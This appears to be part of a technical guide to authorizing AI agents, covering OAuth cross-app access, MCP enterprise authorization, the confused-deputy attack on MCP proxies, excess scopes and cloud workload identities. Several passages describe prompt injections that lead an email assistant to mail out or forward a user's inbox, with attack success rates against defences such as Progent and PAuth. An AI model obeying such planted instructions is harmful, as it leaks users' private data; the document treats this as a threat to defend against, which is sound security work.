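Both methods are simplest when one authorization server covers every service. They are harder to use with the shared drive, because its vendor runs a separate authorization server. The employee may sign in to both the assistant and the drive through the company's identity provider, but the assistant requests access from the drive directly. The identity provider isn't involved in that request, so it can't detect the connection or apply a policy to it.

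Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to bring the identity provider back in. JWT stands for JSON Web Token, a common format for signed tokens. The proposal, also known as Cross-App Access, works as follows:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, which gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
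2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the drive's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy and returns a signed grant. In the words of Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, part of its documentation for Python developers, the grant states that "*this user*, through *this client*, may reach *this MCP server*".
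4. The assistant presents the grant to the drive's authorization server, which verifies it, applies its own rules and issues an ordinary access token.

The ID token's audience is the assistant, so no other service, including the drive, should accept it. The grant's audience is the drive's authorization server. The grant also expires quickly, and the sample in the draft is valid for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

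The drive's vendor keeps control of its service. Its authorization server can refuse the grant or issue a token with fewer permissions than the grant lists, and the drive still accepts only tokens from that server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted the method as an extension called *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. An identity provider keeps a list of approved MCP servers and decides which employees may use each one. It can consider their groups, roles and conditional access rules. An employee signs in once and sees no further approval pages.

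| Method | Where it applies | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Mainly services that share an authorization server | The authorization server | Published IETF standard |
| On-behalf-of flow | Services that accept Entra tokens | Entra, using permissions that users or administrators approved | Microsoft product feature |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Applications from different vendors that trust the same identity provider for sign-in | The identity provider, then the receiving service's authorization server | IETF working-group draft; version 04 of 21 May 2026 had an expiry date of 22 November 2026 |
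| Enterprise-managed authorization | MCP clients and servers that support the extension | The same two parties as for the grant | Optional MCP extension, stable since June 2026 |

The MCP extension is therefore "stable" even though the grant it depends on is still a draft that the IETF may change or abandon. A company that adopts the extension early should expect some rework.

Removing the approval pages leaves the decision to administrators, who are better placed to judge a vendor. An employee who has to approve dozens of connections probably stops reading the pages. But without the pages, she has no occasion to notice that the assistant can read her files. If an administrator approves a server for too many people, nobody is asked again.

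Revoking an employee's access at the identity provider may not immediately end the assistant's access to the drive. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but the drive's authorization server issued the access token that the assistant already holds. The drive has no direct link to the identity provider, so it may accept that token until it expires. The claim in MCP's documentation that revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients" therefore looks too strong.

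The grant only partly identifies the agent. It must name the client application and can include an actor field, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for that field to later work. If one application runs ten agents for the same employee, the drive may not be able to tell them apart.

### The confused deputy

The rules so far assume that the employee approved the application that receives the token. An MCP proxy server can break that assumption because it connects many MCP clients to another company's service while signing in to that service as a single OAuth client. If a stranger can get the proxy to use its authority on the stranger's behalf, the proxy becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy.

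Say the assistant posts its summaries through a proxy for the company's chat service. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make the attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the chat service's authorization server, whichever MCP client is calling.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, so a stranger can obtain a client ID.
- The chat service's authorization server stores a cookie in the employee's browser after she first approves the proxy, and skips the approval page when it sees that cookie again.
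- The proxy doesn't ask the employee to approve each MCP client before it sends her to the chat service.

Under these conditions, an attacker who registers a client and persuades the employee to open a link can access the chat service in her name. Because she has already approved the proxy, the chat service's authorization server doesn't request her consent again. The proxy completes the flow and sends the resulting code to the attacker's client.

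The checks described earlier don't stop this attack. PKCE ties the authorization code to whoever started the flow, which here is the attacker. The redirect address matches exactly because the attacker registered it. The token's audience is the proxy, which is where the attacker uses it.

To prevent this, the proxy should get each employee's consent for each client. It keeps a list of the clients each employee has approved and checks it before sending the employee's browser to the chat service. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests at the chat service and the redirect address. The page must not load inside another site's frame, where an attacker could disguise the approve button.

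If the proxy records the approval in a cookie, it must tie the cookie to one client ID, because a cookie that records only that the employee has consented would recreate the flaw. The proxy must also wait for her approval before it stores the state value for the next step. Otherwise, an attacker can skip the consent page.

In theory, removing any of the four conditions would stop the attack, but the proxy's operator controls only some of them. The chat service decides whether to skip its approval page, and if it doesn't support dynamic registration, the proxy has to use one fixed client ID.

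Replacing dynamic registration with metadata documents probably isn't enough either, because a stranger can publish a metadata document as easily as register a client unless the proxy accepts only trusted domains. Per-client consent is the condition the operator can always fix, but it relies on the employee to reject a client she doesn't recognise, so it is sensible to restrict the domains as well.

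### How many MCP servers use OAuth

Adoption of the extension is hard to measure. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), which announced that the extension was stable, names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta as adopters along with "a growing number of MCP servers", but gives no count. The extension is off by default, and its MCP interest group notes that it is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all work together. Support from any one vendor is therefore weak evidence that a given connection can use it.

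One circulating figure is that 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth. It is a poor guide to how many servers lack OAuth but should have it, because a count of all servers includes local ones, which should not use the OAuth flow. For example, suppose a survey finds OAuth in 85 of 1,000 servers, and all 85 are remote. If 800 of the 1,000 are local, 42.5% of the remote servers use OAuth. If 900 are local, 85% do.

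The survey's result also depends on what it counted as using OAuth. A search of source code for signs of OAuth could count an MCP server that uses OAuth to sign in to the database behind it but accepts calls from anyone. It could also count one that requires OAuth tokens from its callers but reaches the database with a static key. Only the second server uses OAuth to control who can call it.

For a single connection, a reviewer can get better evidence by sending the remote server a request without a token. A server that follows the specification will refuse with a 401 error, and its metadata will identify the authorization server. If the server returns a list of tools instead, the reviewer should find out whether it authenticates callers when they use those tools.

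## How much a token lets an agent do

An authorization server can issue the assistant a token for one service, in one employee's name, that expires within the hour. The token may still let the assistant delete every file she owns. Its audience limits where it works, its lifetime limits when, and its scopes determine which actions it allows.

### Measuring excess privilege

Excess privilege is the set of operations that a caller's granted scopes allow but its task doesn't need. If G is the set of allowed operations and N is the set of needed ones, the excess is G \ N. If G leaves out any part of N, the task fails.

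The weekly summary needs four operations. Suppose the three services offer these scopes:

| Service | The task needs | A broad scope allows | A narrow scope allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Read rows | Read, add, change and delete rows; change the table's structure | Read rows |
| Shared drive | List files; read files | List, read, upload, edit, delete and share files | List files; read files; read earlier versions |
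| Chat | Post messages | Post, read, edit and delete messages; create channels; invite guests | Post messages; edit its own messages |
| Total operations | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Excess | | 13 | 2 |

The 13 excess operations under the broad scopes include every operation that could destroy data or let an outsider into the chat. But the table doesn't show how far each operation reaches. The narrow chat scope allows posting in every channel, so if the company has 50 channels and the summary goes to one, the assistant can post in 49 channels it doesn't need.

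Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, measured excess in real products. They took the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and counted the API methods (individual operations) that each connector's scopes allowed. They then worked out the smallest set of scopes that would support every tool the connector offered. Six connectors had more access than they needed:

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes | Excess |
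|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

ChatGPT's interface advertised read-only access to Gmail and Calendar, but the scopes also let ChatGPT change and delete messages and events. Part of Claude's excess access to file storage came from an optional scope. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed their connectors since the measurement in 2025.

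These figures understate the excess for any one user, because the minimum covers everything the connector can do. An employee who uses the Gmail connector only to find an invoice needs far fewer than 32 methods.

The code an agent runs can also do more than the user's task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) covers 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. It identified actions that go beyond the user's task in 6,590 of them, nearly 10%.

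### Whose rights limit the token

With delegated access, the agent can do only what the token's scopes and the user's own rights both allow:

effective permissions = token's scopes ∩ user's own rights

Suppose the shared drive holds 10,000 files and the employee can open 300 of them. When the assistant acts for her, a read scope lets it read those 300. The scheduled assistant isn't limited by an employee's permissions, so the same scope lets it read all 10,000.

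Microsoft Graph, the API for a company's Microsoft 365 data, uses some of the same names for delegated and application permissions. Mail.Read covers the signed-in user's mailbox as a delegated permission, but as an application permission it covers every mailbox in the company unless an administrator restricts it. A reviewer therefore needs to know a permission's type as well as its name.

Delegated access gives little protection when the user has extensive rights. If an IT administrator who can open all 10,000 files connects the assistant, the assistant can read as much as the scheduled version can. Broad scopes are a problem for ordinary users too, because an assistant with full access can delete any file the employee can delete.

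Some services let an administrator share a single folder with the scheduled assistant's identity. If the summary draws on one folder of 20 files, sharing only that folder reduces the number of files the assistant can open from 10,000 to 20. Application-only access is then narrower than delegated access, which would still cover all 300 files the employee can open.

### When no grant is the smallest

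Some tasks have no single smallest grant that works, so least privilege doesn't always settle which grant to use. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, where either of two scopes is enough. The bigquery scope allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something. The cloud-platform.read-only scope allows 565, of which Xu counts 61 as changes. Neither set of operations contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about exposure or about damage.

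Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has no single smallest grant. This was true of between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks. The tasks were based on how each vendor groups its operations, so the rates for agents' real work could be quite different.

Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but permissions with the same rating can differ greatly in how many endpoints (addressable operations in the API) they reach. For example, either of two permissions allows listing and creating the grants that applications hold. Both are rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. The narrower permission is still dangerous because its holder can create grants, so a low endpoint count doesn't guarantee low risk.

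Language models can choose badly when they see only the names of permissions. Xu asked six frontier models to pick from lists of minimal grants, and they picked the one that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. That rose to 79.9% when Xu also showed them how many operations each grant allowed. Names can mislead people too. Zhu and colleagues point out that Outlook's Mail.Read looks like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't one.

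MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, computes the grant from each service's documentation instead. It chooses the scopes that minimise

Σ cost(v) · x_v

Here x_v is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that scope v allows. For each call in the agent's plan, the grant must include at least one scope that allows it. Solving for the whole plan matters because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods work with scopes from different branches of its permission hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not produce the narrowest grant for the plan.

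The cost function has to break ties, which requires a judgment about risk. A function that counts methods would favour the bigquery scope, although it allows more than twice as many changes as the read-only one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This makes more sense for an administrator setting up the scheduled assistant than for an employee who wants a summary before a meeting.

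### How an MCP client chooses its scopes

Most MCP clients have no such solver. They rely on the server to tell them which scopes to request, in a sequence that Model Context Protocol's authorization specification sets out:

1. When the server refuses the assistant's first request, the refusal should name the scopes that the request needs, and the assistant asks for those.
2. If the refusal names no scopes, the assistant asks for every scope listed in the server's metadata. If there is no list either, it leaves the scopes out of its request.
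3. Later, the assistant tries an operation that its token doesn't cover. The server refuses with a 403 error and should name all the scopes that the operation needs.
4. The assistant adds these to the scopes it requested before and asks the authorization server for a new token, which usually means another approval by the employee.
5. The assistant retries the operation, but only a few times before it treats the refusal as final.

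Steps 3 to 5 are called step-up authorization. If the employee asks the assistant to save its summary as a file, she gives it write access when it first needs to write, so the reason for the request is obvious to her.

An agent acting on its own behalf may request more access, known as a step-up, or stop. Stopping is usually better for the scheduled assistant, because nobody is there on Monday morning to approve the request. The administrator can then treat a 403 error as a sign that the task has changed or that something has led the assistant to act outside it.

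Servers can choose how much access to ask for at each step. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a minimum approach, which includes only the scopes the operation needs, and an extended approach, which adds scopes the client may need soon. It recommends an approach in between, which includes related scopes that people commonly use together. This allows some excess privilege in return for fewer approval pages.

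The guidance also lists common mistakes by server developers:

- They publish every possible scope in the metadata. A client that follows step 2 will request them all.
- They define catch-all scopes such as "full access".
- They bundle unrelated permissions to avoid asking again later.
- They name the entire list of scopes in every refusal, which defeats the purpose of step-up.
- They change what a scope means without giving it a new version, so an old approval may cover something the employee never agreed to.
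- They treat the scopes in a token as sufficient and don't check whether this user may do this to this record. Delegated access then loses the limit set by the user's own rights.

### Two rules that can add privilege

The specification tells clients to follow least privilege, but two of its rules can work against this. The first is the fallback in step 2. If the drive's server lists scopes for reading, writing and sharing, but its refusal doesn't specify any of them, the assistant requests all three. It then gets access to the six operations of the broad scope, although its task needs only two.

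The maintainers reason that MCP clients are general-purpose programs that don't know enough about each service to pick scopes. If the client asks for every scope in the metadata list, the authorization server and the user can decide what to allow. The maintainers also intend the list to hold only the scopes needed for basic functions. The rule does little harm if the developer keeps the list that short.

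But publishing every scope is the first mistake on their own list. In their example of a dangerous stolen token, the server had listed every scope and the client had requested them all. The employee's approval is a weak safeguard, because many approval pages make her accept or refuse the whole set, and she may know less about the scopes than the developer who wrote the list.

The developer of the company's assistant knows its task, so the argument about general-purpose clients doesn't apply. The fallback is a recommendation, so the developer can configure the assistant to request only the read scope. The authorization server can also issue fewer scopes than the client requested.

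The other rule is the addition in step 4. If S is the set of scopes the assistant has already requested and C is the set named in the latest refusal, the next request is for

S_new = S ∪ C

The set of permissions can grow but never shrink. If the employee asks the assistant to save one file in March, the assistant may still have write access in December, despite not having needed it since.

The rule is useful because a server that refuses a write may name only the write scope. If the assistant then requested a token with that scope alone, its next read would fail and the employee would have to approve reading again. Having the client keep track of its scopes also means that servers don't have to.

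Xu's results suggest that adding permissions step by step within one task rarely gives an agent a larger grant than the task needs. He simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations, each within one of 397 Google APIs. A program that took the narrowest grant at each step finished with the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. A program that always took the widest minimal grant exceeded the smallest one in only 5.5% of cases.

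These workflows ended after a few steps, but an employee's connection can last for years and cover many unrelated tasks. *CreepScope* (2026) makes the same distinction: "Pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." Each step-up may be justified when the employee approves it, but the accumulated grant can still be far too broad for what the assistant does a week later.

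One fix is to let permissions expire. MiniScope gives the agent a temporary copy of the user's permissions for each session. Any permission she adds disappears when the session ends, unless she chooses to always allow it. An MCP client could do something similar by keeping a read-only token for routine work, requesting a separate token when it needs to write, and discarding that token afterwards. The user would have to approve write access again the next time, which seems reasonable if she needs it only a few times a year.

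### What valid permissions cannot prevent

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to read the week's customer email and reply to each sender. The assistant needs one scope to read mail and another to send it. If the company grants only those two, the assistant has no excess privilege as measured by scopes.

One of the messages contains a prompt injection that gets the assistant to email the contents of the mailbox to an outside address. The token's scopes and the employee's own rights permit both reading and sending mail, so the mail service allows both. A short token lifetime wouldn't prevent the leak, which takes only seconds.

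The employee may never notice. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar example, in which an agent follows an injected instruction to forward the inbox and then completes the summary the user asked for.

The scopes fail because they name an operation without its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers, so her approval also covers a different amount or recipient. In the paper's simulations, every call that kept the operation but altered such details passed the scope check. MiniScope has the same limitation, since the paper excludes attacks that stay within the permissions the user has granted.

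Some agent software doesn't even check the operation properly. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the defaults in common agent frameworks treat giving an agent a tool as authorizing every use of it. Removing the "send" tool prevents the leak, but a developer who keeps it has to add a rule about when the agent may use it.

Another option is to prohibit dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes credentials that depend on the task, with an upper limit for each role and a list of permissions that no agent may hold together. Under such a rule, an agent that reads mail from strangers couldn't also send mail to arbitrary addresses. It could draft replies for the employee to send, which protects the mailbox but automates less than she wanted.

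The assistant has to both read and post to produce the weekly summary, but the company can limit its posting to one channel without outside guests. With that limit, an injection can still make the assistant post details that don't belong in the summary, but only employees will see them.

### Limits finer than a scope

Fixing the channel means controlling the arguments of a call, which ordinary scopes rarely do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can apply least privilege:

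- the tools that the agent can see;
- whether the current step needs the tool;
- the arguments of the call, such as a recipient, a file path or an amount;
- how much of the result goes back to the model;
- what a sub-agent receives when the agent delegates part of its work.

For the assistant, limiting the results could mean removing customers' phone numbers from the rows before the model sees them. A prompt injection then can't make the assistant post those numbers, whatever its chat permissions.

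Several standards address the other levels. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) extends OAuth to let a client send a structured description of the access it wants instead of a plain scope name. The assistant could request permission to post in one specific channel, and a payment agent could request permission to pay a specific shop a stated amount. The service must define and enforce these descriptions, so a company can't add them to a vendor's API on its own.

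Sharma and colleagues argue that this extension still falls short because, if each call needs its own description, the user has to approve every step, and some details aren't known in advance. For example, nobody can write down the amount for "pay a quarter of my balance" until the bank has returned the balance. This objection is much stronger for agents that take open-ended requests than for the weekly summary, which always goes to the same channel and would need only one approval.

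When the MCP server passes the assistant's request to other services inside the same company, each service receives a Transaction Token that carries the context of the original request. According to NIST, the aim is to narrow authority with each delegation. A service at the end of the chain could then use the token to determine that the request began as a weekly summary and refuse to change a record.

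AuthZEN, an interface from the OpenID Foundation, standardises how a service checks, before it acts, whether a caller may perform a given action on a given resource in the current circumstances. A separate policy engine makes the decision, so a company can keep one set of rules for many services, though someone still has to write them.

A company can also check each tool call with a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of rules and blocks any call the rules don't allow. Like a broker, it should hold the credential, or the agent could call the service directly and avoid the check. In MiniScope, for example, the agent gets only a session token, and MiniScope attaches the real credential after checking the call.

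A permitted call can also give the agent a new resource, such as a link to another file or a newly created account. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to use that resource as a separate decision, because the rule that allowed the call doesn't determine it.

### Tests of per-task and per-call limits

The hard part of checking each call is writing rules for tasks that nobody knows in advance. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, has a language model write them and limits the damage if that model makes a mistake:

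1. The model reads the user's request and writes the initial rules. If the request is to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the call with the rules and blocks it if no rule allows it.
3. After each result, the model can propose new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't.
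4. Rules that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once. Rules that widen it need approval.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, moves the check to the services. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase's server reads the same request and works out that it should expect a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. Citi returns the balance in an envelope that records its source and is signed so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

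The tests of these two systems and MiniScope measured different things:

| | Zhu and colleagues (MiniScope) | Shi and colleagues (Progent) | Sharma and colleagues (PAuth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system limits | Scopes for each task | Tools and arguments for each call | Calls to those that the task implies |
| Tasks | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that plant injections in what the agent reads | 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, built on AgentDojo |
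| Compared with | No limits; approval of each method; a model that picks the scopes | No defence; six other defences on AgentDojo and three on ASB | Ordinary OAuth scopes |
| Attack success | Not measured | AgentDojo: 39.9% without a defence, 1.0% with Progent. ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | None of the 634 calls got through |
| Cost to the user | 1–6% more running time; approval for 18–60% of simulated requests | About as many legitimate tasks completed as without a defence | All 100 legitimate tasks went through |

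Progent's results are encouraging because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every loosening of its rules, to imitate a careless user. In their comparison, a defence that picks the needed tools in advance but doesn't check their arguments blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through than Progent did, which supports checking arguments.

With human review, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. That figure deserves less weight because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who knows about security and rejects every malicious recipient. Real reviewers get tired, though Progent would need their approval fairly rarely, because only 6% of the rule changes widened access.

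Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be less vulnerable to these attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. That is still a large relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is much smaller than in the headline result.

A 1% success rate is also a larger risk if an attacker can try often. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. A rule that blocks one will usually block others like it, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed to defeat Progent itself, and the success rate rose only marginally.

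*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. Malicious text in a tool's result may lead Progent to loosen its own rules, and the system does nothing about attacks that affect only the agent's written answer. The solver in step 3 handles the first objection as long as someone reviews the wider rules instead of approving everything. The second objection still stands, because a false customer comment could make the weekly summary wrong without causing a forbidden call.

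PAuth's perfect score needs similar caution because Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, by changing arguments, swapping tools or skipping conditions in known tasks. Even if the 634 calls were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. PAuth also depends on the user giving a clear task and checking it before submitting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

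The bigger obstacle for PAuth is adoption. Every service has to run a language model that can interpret the task, and services have to sign the values they return. A company can install Progent or MiniScope between its own agent and its tools, but it can't make its bank or its drive vendor support PAuth.

Narrow scopes create work for users. In MiniScope's tests, simulated Gmail users had to approve 18% to 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user who judged each request for herself needed about a quarter of the approvals that approving each method separately would have required. Even 18% would be tiresome for an employee who uses the assistant all day.

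None of the three systems has been shown to be better than the others, because nobody has tested them on the same tasks with the same measures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria and suggests measuring wrongly blocked calls, delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

The scheduled assistant avoids much of this difficulty because its task is known in advance. An administrator can write rules by hand that let it read rows from the customer table, list and read files in one folder, and post to one channel, and that block everything else. No model has to interpret a request, and no text in a customer comment can change the rules. An injection could still affect what the assistant writes in that channel, so the company should also remove customer details that the summary doesn't use from the query.

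## Managed identities and other credentials that store no secret

The OAuth flow for the shared drive starts by showing an employee an approval page. The scheduled assistant runs with nobody signed in, so it uses OAuth's client credentials flow instead. It authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives an access token in its own name. That token can be limited in scope and short-lived, but the assistant must first prove its identity to get it.

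A client secret is the easiest proof of identity, but it is static, so a thief who copies it can keep requesting new tokens. A certificate is somewhat better because the assistant signs its request with a private key and never sends the key itself. But someone could still copy the private key file, and the company has to renew the certificate before it expires.

A cloud provider can confirm the identity of software it hosts without a stored password, because it already knows which software it is running on which machine.

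### How a managed identity works

Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* sets out the sequence for Azure. For the scheduled assistant it looks like this:

1. An administrator turns on a managed identity for the virtual machine that runs the assistant. Azure creates a service principal for it in Entra.
2. Azure passes the identity's client ID and certificate to the machine's metadata service, a local endpoint that programs can reach only from inside the machine.
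3. The administrator gives the identity permission to read the customer database.
4. On Monday morning, the assistant's program sends the metadata service a request that names the database as the audience.
5. Azure uses the certificate to request an access token from Entra, and the program receives the token.
6. The program sends the token to the database, which checks it and runs the query.

A managed identity still relies on a long-lived secret, but Azure holds it and replaces it automatically. The developer never handles the secret, so it can't end up in a configuration file or an old commit. The program still receives an access token, though, and that token is usually a bearer credential.

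Azure offers two kinds of managed identity. A system-assigned identity belongs to one machine or service, and Azure deletes it along with that resource. A user-assigned identity is a separate object that several machines can share, and it remains until someone deletes it. A system-assigned identity suits an assistant that runs on one machine. If the company replaces its machines every week, a user-assigned identity keeps the permissions in place, but someone must delete it when the company retires the assistant.

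### Workload identity federation

A managed identity helps only with services that accept tokens from the same identity provider. Some other services support workload identity federation, in which they accept signed statements from the platform that runs the software and exchange them for their own tokens.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced a version for calls from its cloud to outside services in November 2025, as AWS (2025) announced. If the assistant ran there, the connection to an outside vendor would work as follows:

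1. An administrator enables the feature. AWS creates an issuer address for the company's account and, according to AWS's *EnableOutboundWebIdentityFederation*, publishes there the keys that anyone can use to verify its signatures.
2. At the vendor, an administrator creates a trust record that lists the issuer, subject and audience to accept.
3. When the assistant runs, its program asks AWS for a signed token and names the vendor as the audience.
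4. The program sends the signed token to the vendor.
5. The vendor verifies the signature with the published keys and compares the token with the trust record.
6. If everything matches, the vendor issues its own access token.

Each field in the trust record keeps out a different caller:

| Field | What the record should contain | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The address for the company's own AWS account | Software in anyone else's account |
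| Subject | The identity of the assistant | Other software in the company's account |
| Audience | The vendor's service | Anyone presenting a token that the assistant requested for another service |

The subject is probably the easiest to get wrong, because the connection works without it. If the record checks only the issuer and the audience, any program in the account that can request such a token can sign in as the assistant. A vendor may also use tags in place of a subject. *AWS Web Identity Token*, from SPIRL, which sells workload identity software, describes a check on the tags that administrators attach to an AWS identity and calls them the method's main access control.

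The signed token lasts five minutes unless the program requests another duration between one minute and an hour, according to AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken*. It can also list up to ten audiences, which brings back the risk that one service will use the token at another. An administrator can prevent this with AWS policies that restrict which audiences a program may request and how long the token may last. The sample policy in AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies* allows two named audiences and a duration of at most five minutes.

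AWS intends the signed token only to prove identity, and the vendor's own token may last much longer, so a reviewer should ask the vendor how long its tokens last.

### SPIFFE and WIMSE

Each cloud has its own format for a program's identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives software the same kind of identity wherever it runs. A SPIFFE ID is a name made up of a trust domain, which is usually one organisation's set of systems, and a path that identifies the program.

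An administrator registers each ID along with the properties the software must have, such as the machine it runs on and the account it runs under. When the software starts, a helper program on the same machine checks those properties, and the software then receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its ID. The software stores no secret beforehand.

Any software that matches the registered properties can get the identity. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, a set of project notes, includes a sample entry that gives an identity to software running under user ID 0, the administrator account, on one Google Cloud machine. Any process with full control of that machine would therefore qualify. The notes also show that two trust domains don't accept each other's certificates by default. Each needs the other's verification keys, much as a vendor needs the issuer's keys in federation.

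SPIFFE identifies the program that makes a call, but a request from an agent may pass through several systems owned by different parties. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is developing standards for this case. Fisher and Galluzzo at NIST list WIMSE among the emerging standards that build on SPIFFE and OAuth, but describe SPIFFE and OAuth themselves as ready to use. A company can therefore reasonably ask a vendor today whether it supports SPIFFE or OAuth, and follow WIMSE as it develops.

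### How Entra builds agent identities from a blueprint

A managed identity belongs to the machine or service that runs the software. If that machine runs ten agents, all ten connect to a database under the same identity. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which is now generally available, adds a separate identity for each agent, with its own permissions and log entries.

As described earlier, the credential for these identities sits on their shared blueprint. It can be a client secret, a certificate or a federated credential, which is a trust record in Entra that accepts tokens from a managed identity. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* recommends the managed identity and warns against client secrets in production. With a managed identity, the scheduled assistant gets its database token in four steps:

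1. The assistant's program gets a managed identity token from the local endpoint.
2. It sends that token to Entra as the blueprint's credential and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra compares the token with the trust record and returns an exchange token.
3. The program presents the exchange token to Entra in the name of the agent identity and asks for access to the database.
4. Entra checks that it issued the exchange token to the blueprint, and that the token's subject is an agent identity belonging to that blueprint. It then issues an access token with the agent as subject and the database as audience.

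Older descriptions of step 4, including Microsoft's own documentation, wrongly give the blueprint as the audience of the exchange token. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected the error in August 2026. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, of the security firm Semperis, decoded such a token and found that it matched the corrected text. A company that uses Microsoft's libraries never has to deal with this, which is a good reason to use them.

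The chain separates the machine's identity from the agent's permissions. The administrator gives the read role to the agent identity, so the managed identity needs no access to the database. If the database log shows an unusual query, the company can tell which agent made it and withdraw that agent's role without affecting the others.

However, the separation doesn't protect agents from each other if they share a blueprint. A blueprint can request tokens for all of its agents, and the program names the agent identity it wants in step 2, so an intruder who controls the program can request a token for whichever agent has the most access. Agents with very different permissions should have separate blueprints and run on separate hosts.

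Microsoft notes that disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating, which helps an administrator act quickly. A blueprint can also pass permissions on to every agent made from it. Compass Security found in its tests that these inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity itself, so a reviewer has to check the blueprint and its blueprint principal, the object that represents it in the company's directory.

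Compass Security also found in tests that a blueprint's owners and holders of two built-in administrator roles could add new credentials to it. A blueprint that starts with a managed identity can therefore later acquire a client secret, which is a static key, without any change to the agent. Reviewers should check a blueprint's credentials as well as its owners.

Extra care makes sense with blueprints from outside vendors. When customers add a vendor's blueprint to their own directories, the vendor keeps the credential. The customers store no secret, but they depend on the vendor to protect that credential. Anyone who obtains it can sign in to each customer's directory as that blueprint, create new agent identities there and use whatever permissions the customer allowed those identities to inherit.

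### What AWS and Google Cloud offer agents

An agent on AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, connects to AWS services through an execution role, an AWS identity whose temporary credentials come from a local metadata service. For outside services, the agent uses a workload identity, described in AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, to open a vault that holds OAuth tokens and API keys. The workload identity protects these stored secrets but doesn't replace them. AWS creates one automatically when a developer deploys an agent on AgentCore, and developers can create one by hand for an agent that runs elsewhere.

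Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE ID and a 24-hour certificate, which Google renews. Developers can create long-lived keys for the older service accounts but not for these identities, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*. Google also ties each access token to the agent's certificate. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a token used outside the agent's own runtime fails with a 401 error.

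| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | An agent identity made from a blueprint | A workload identity for stored credentials, and an execution role for AWS services | A SPIFFE ID based on the resource that hosts the agent |
| How the agent proves it | The blueprint's credential, preferably a managed identity | Temporary credentials from the metadata service | A certificate that lasts 24 hours |
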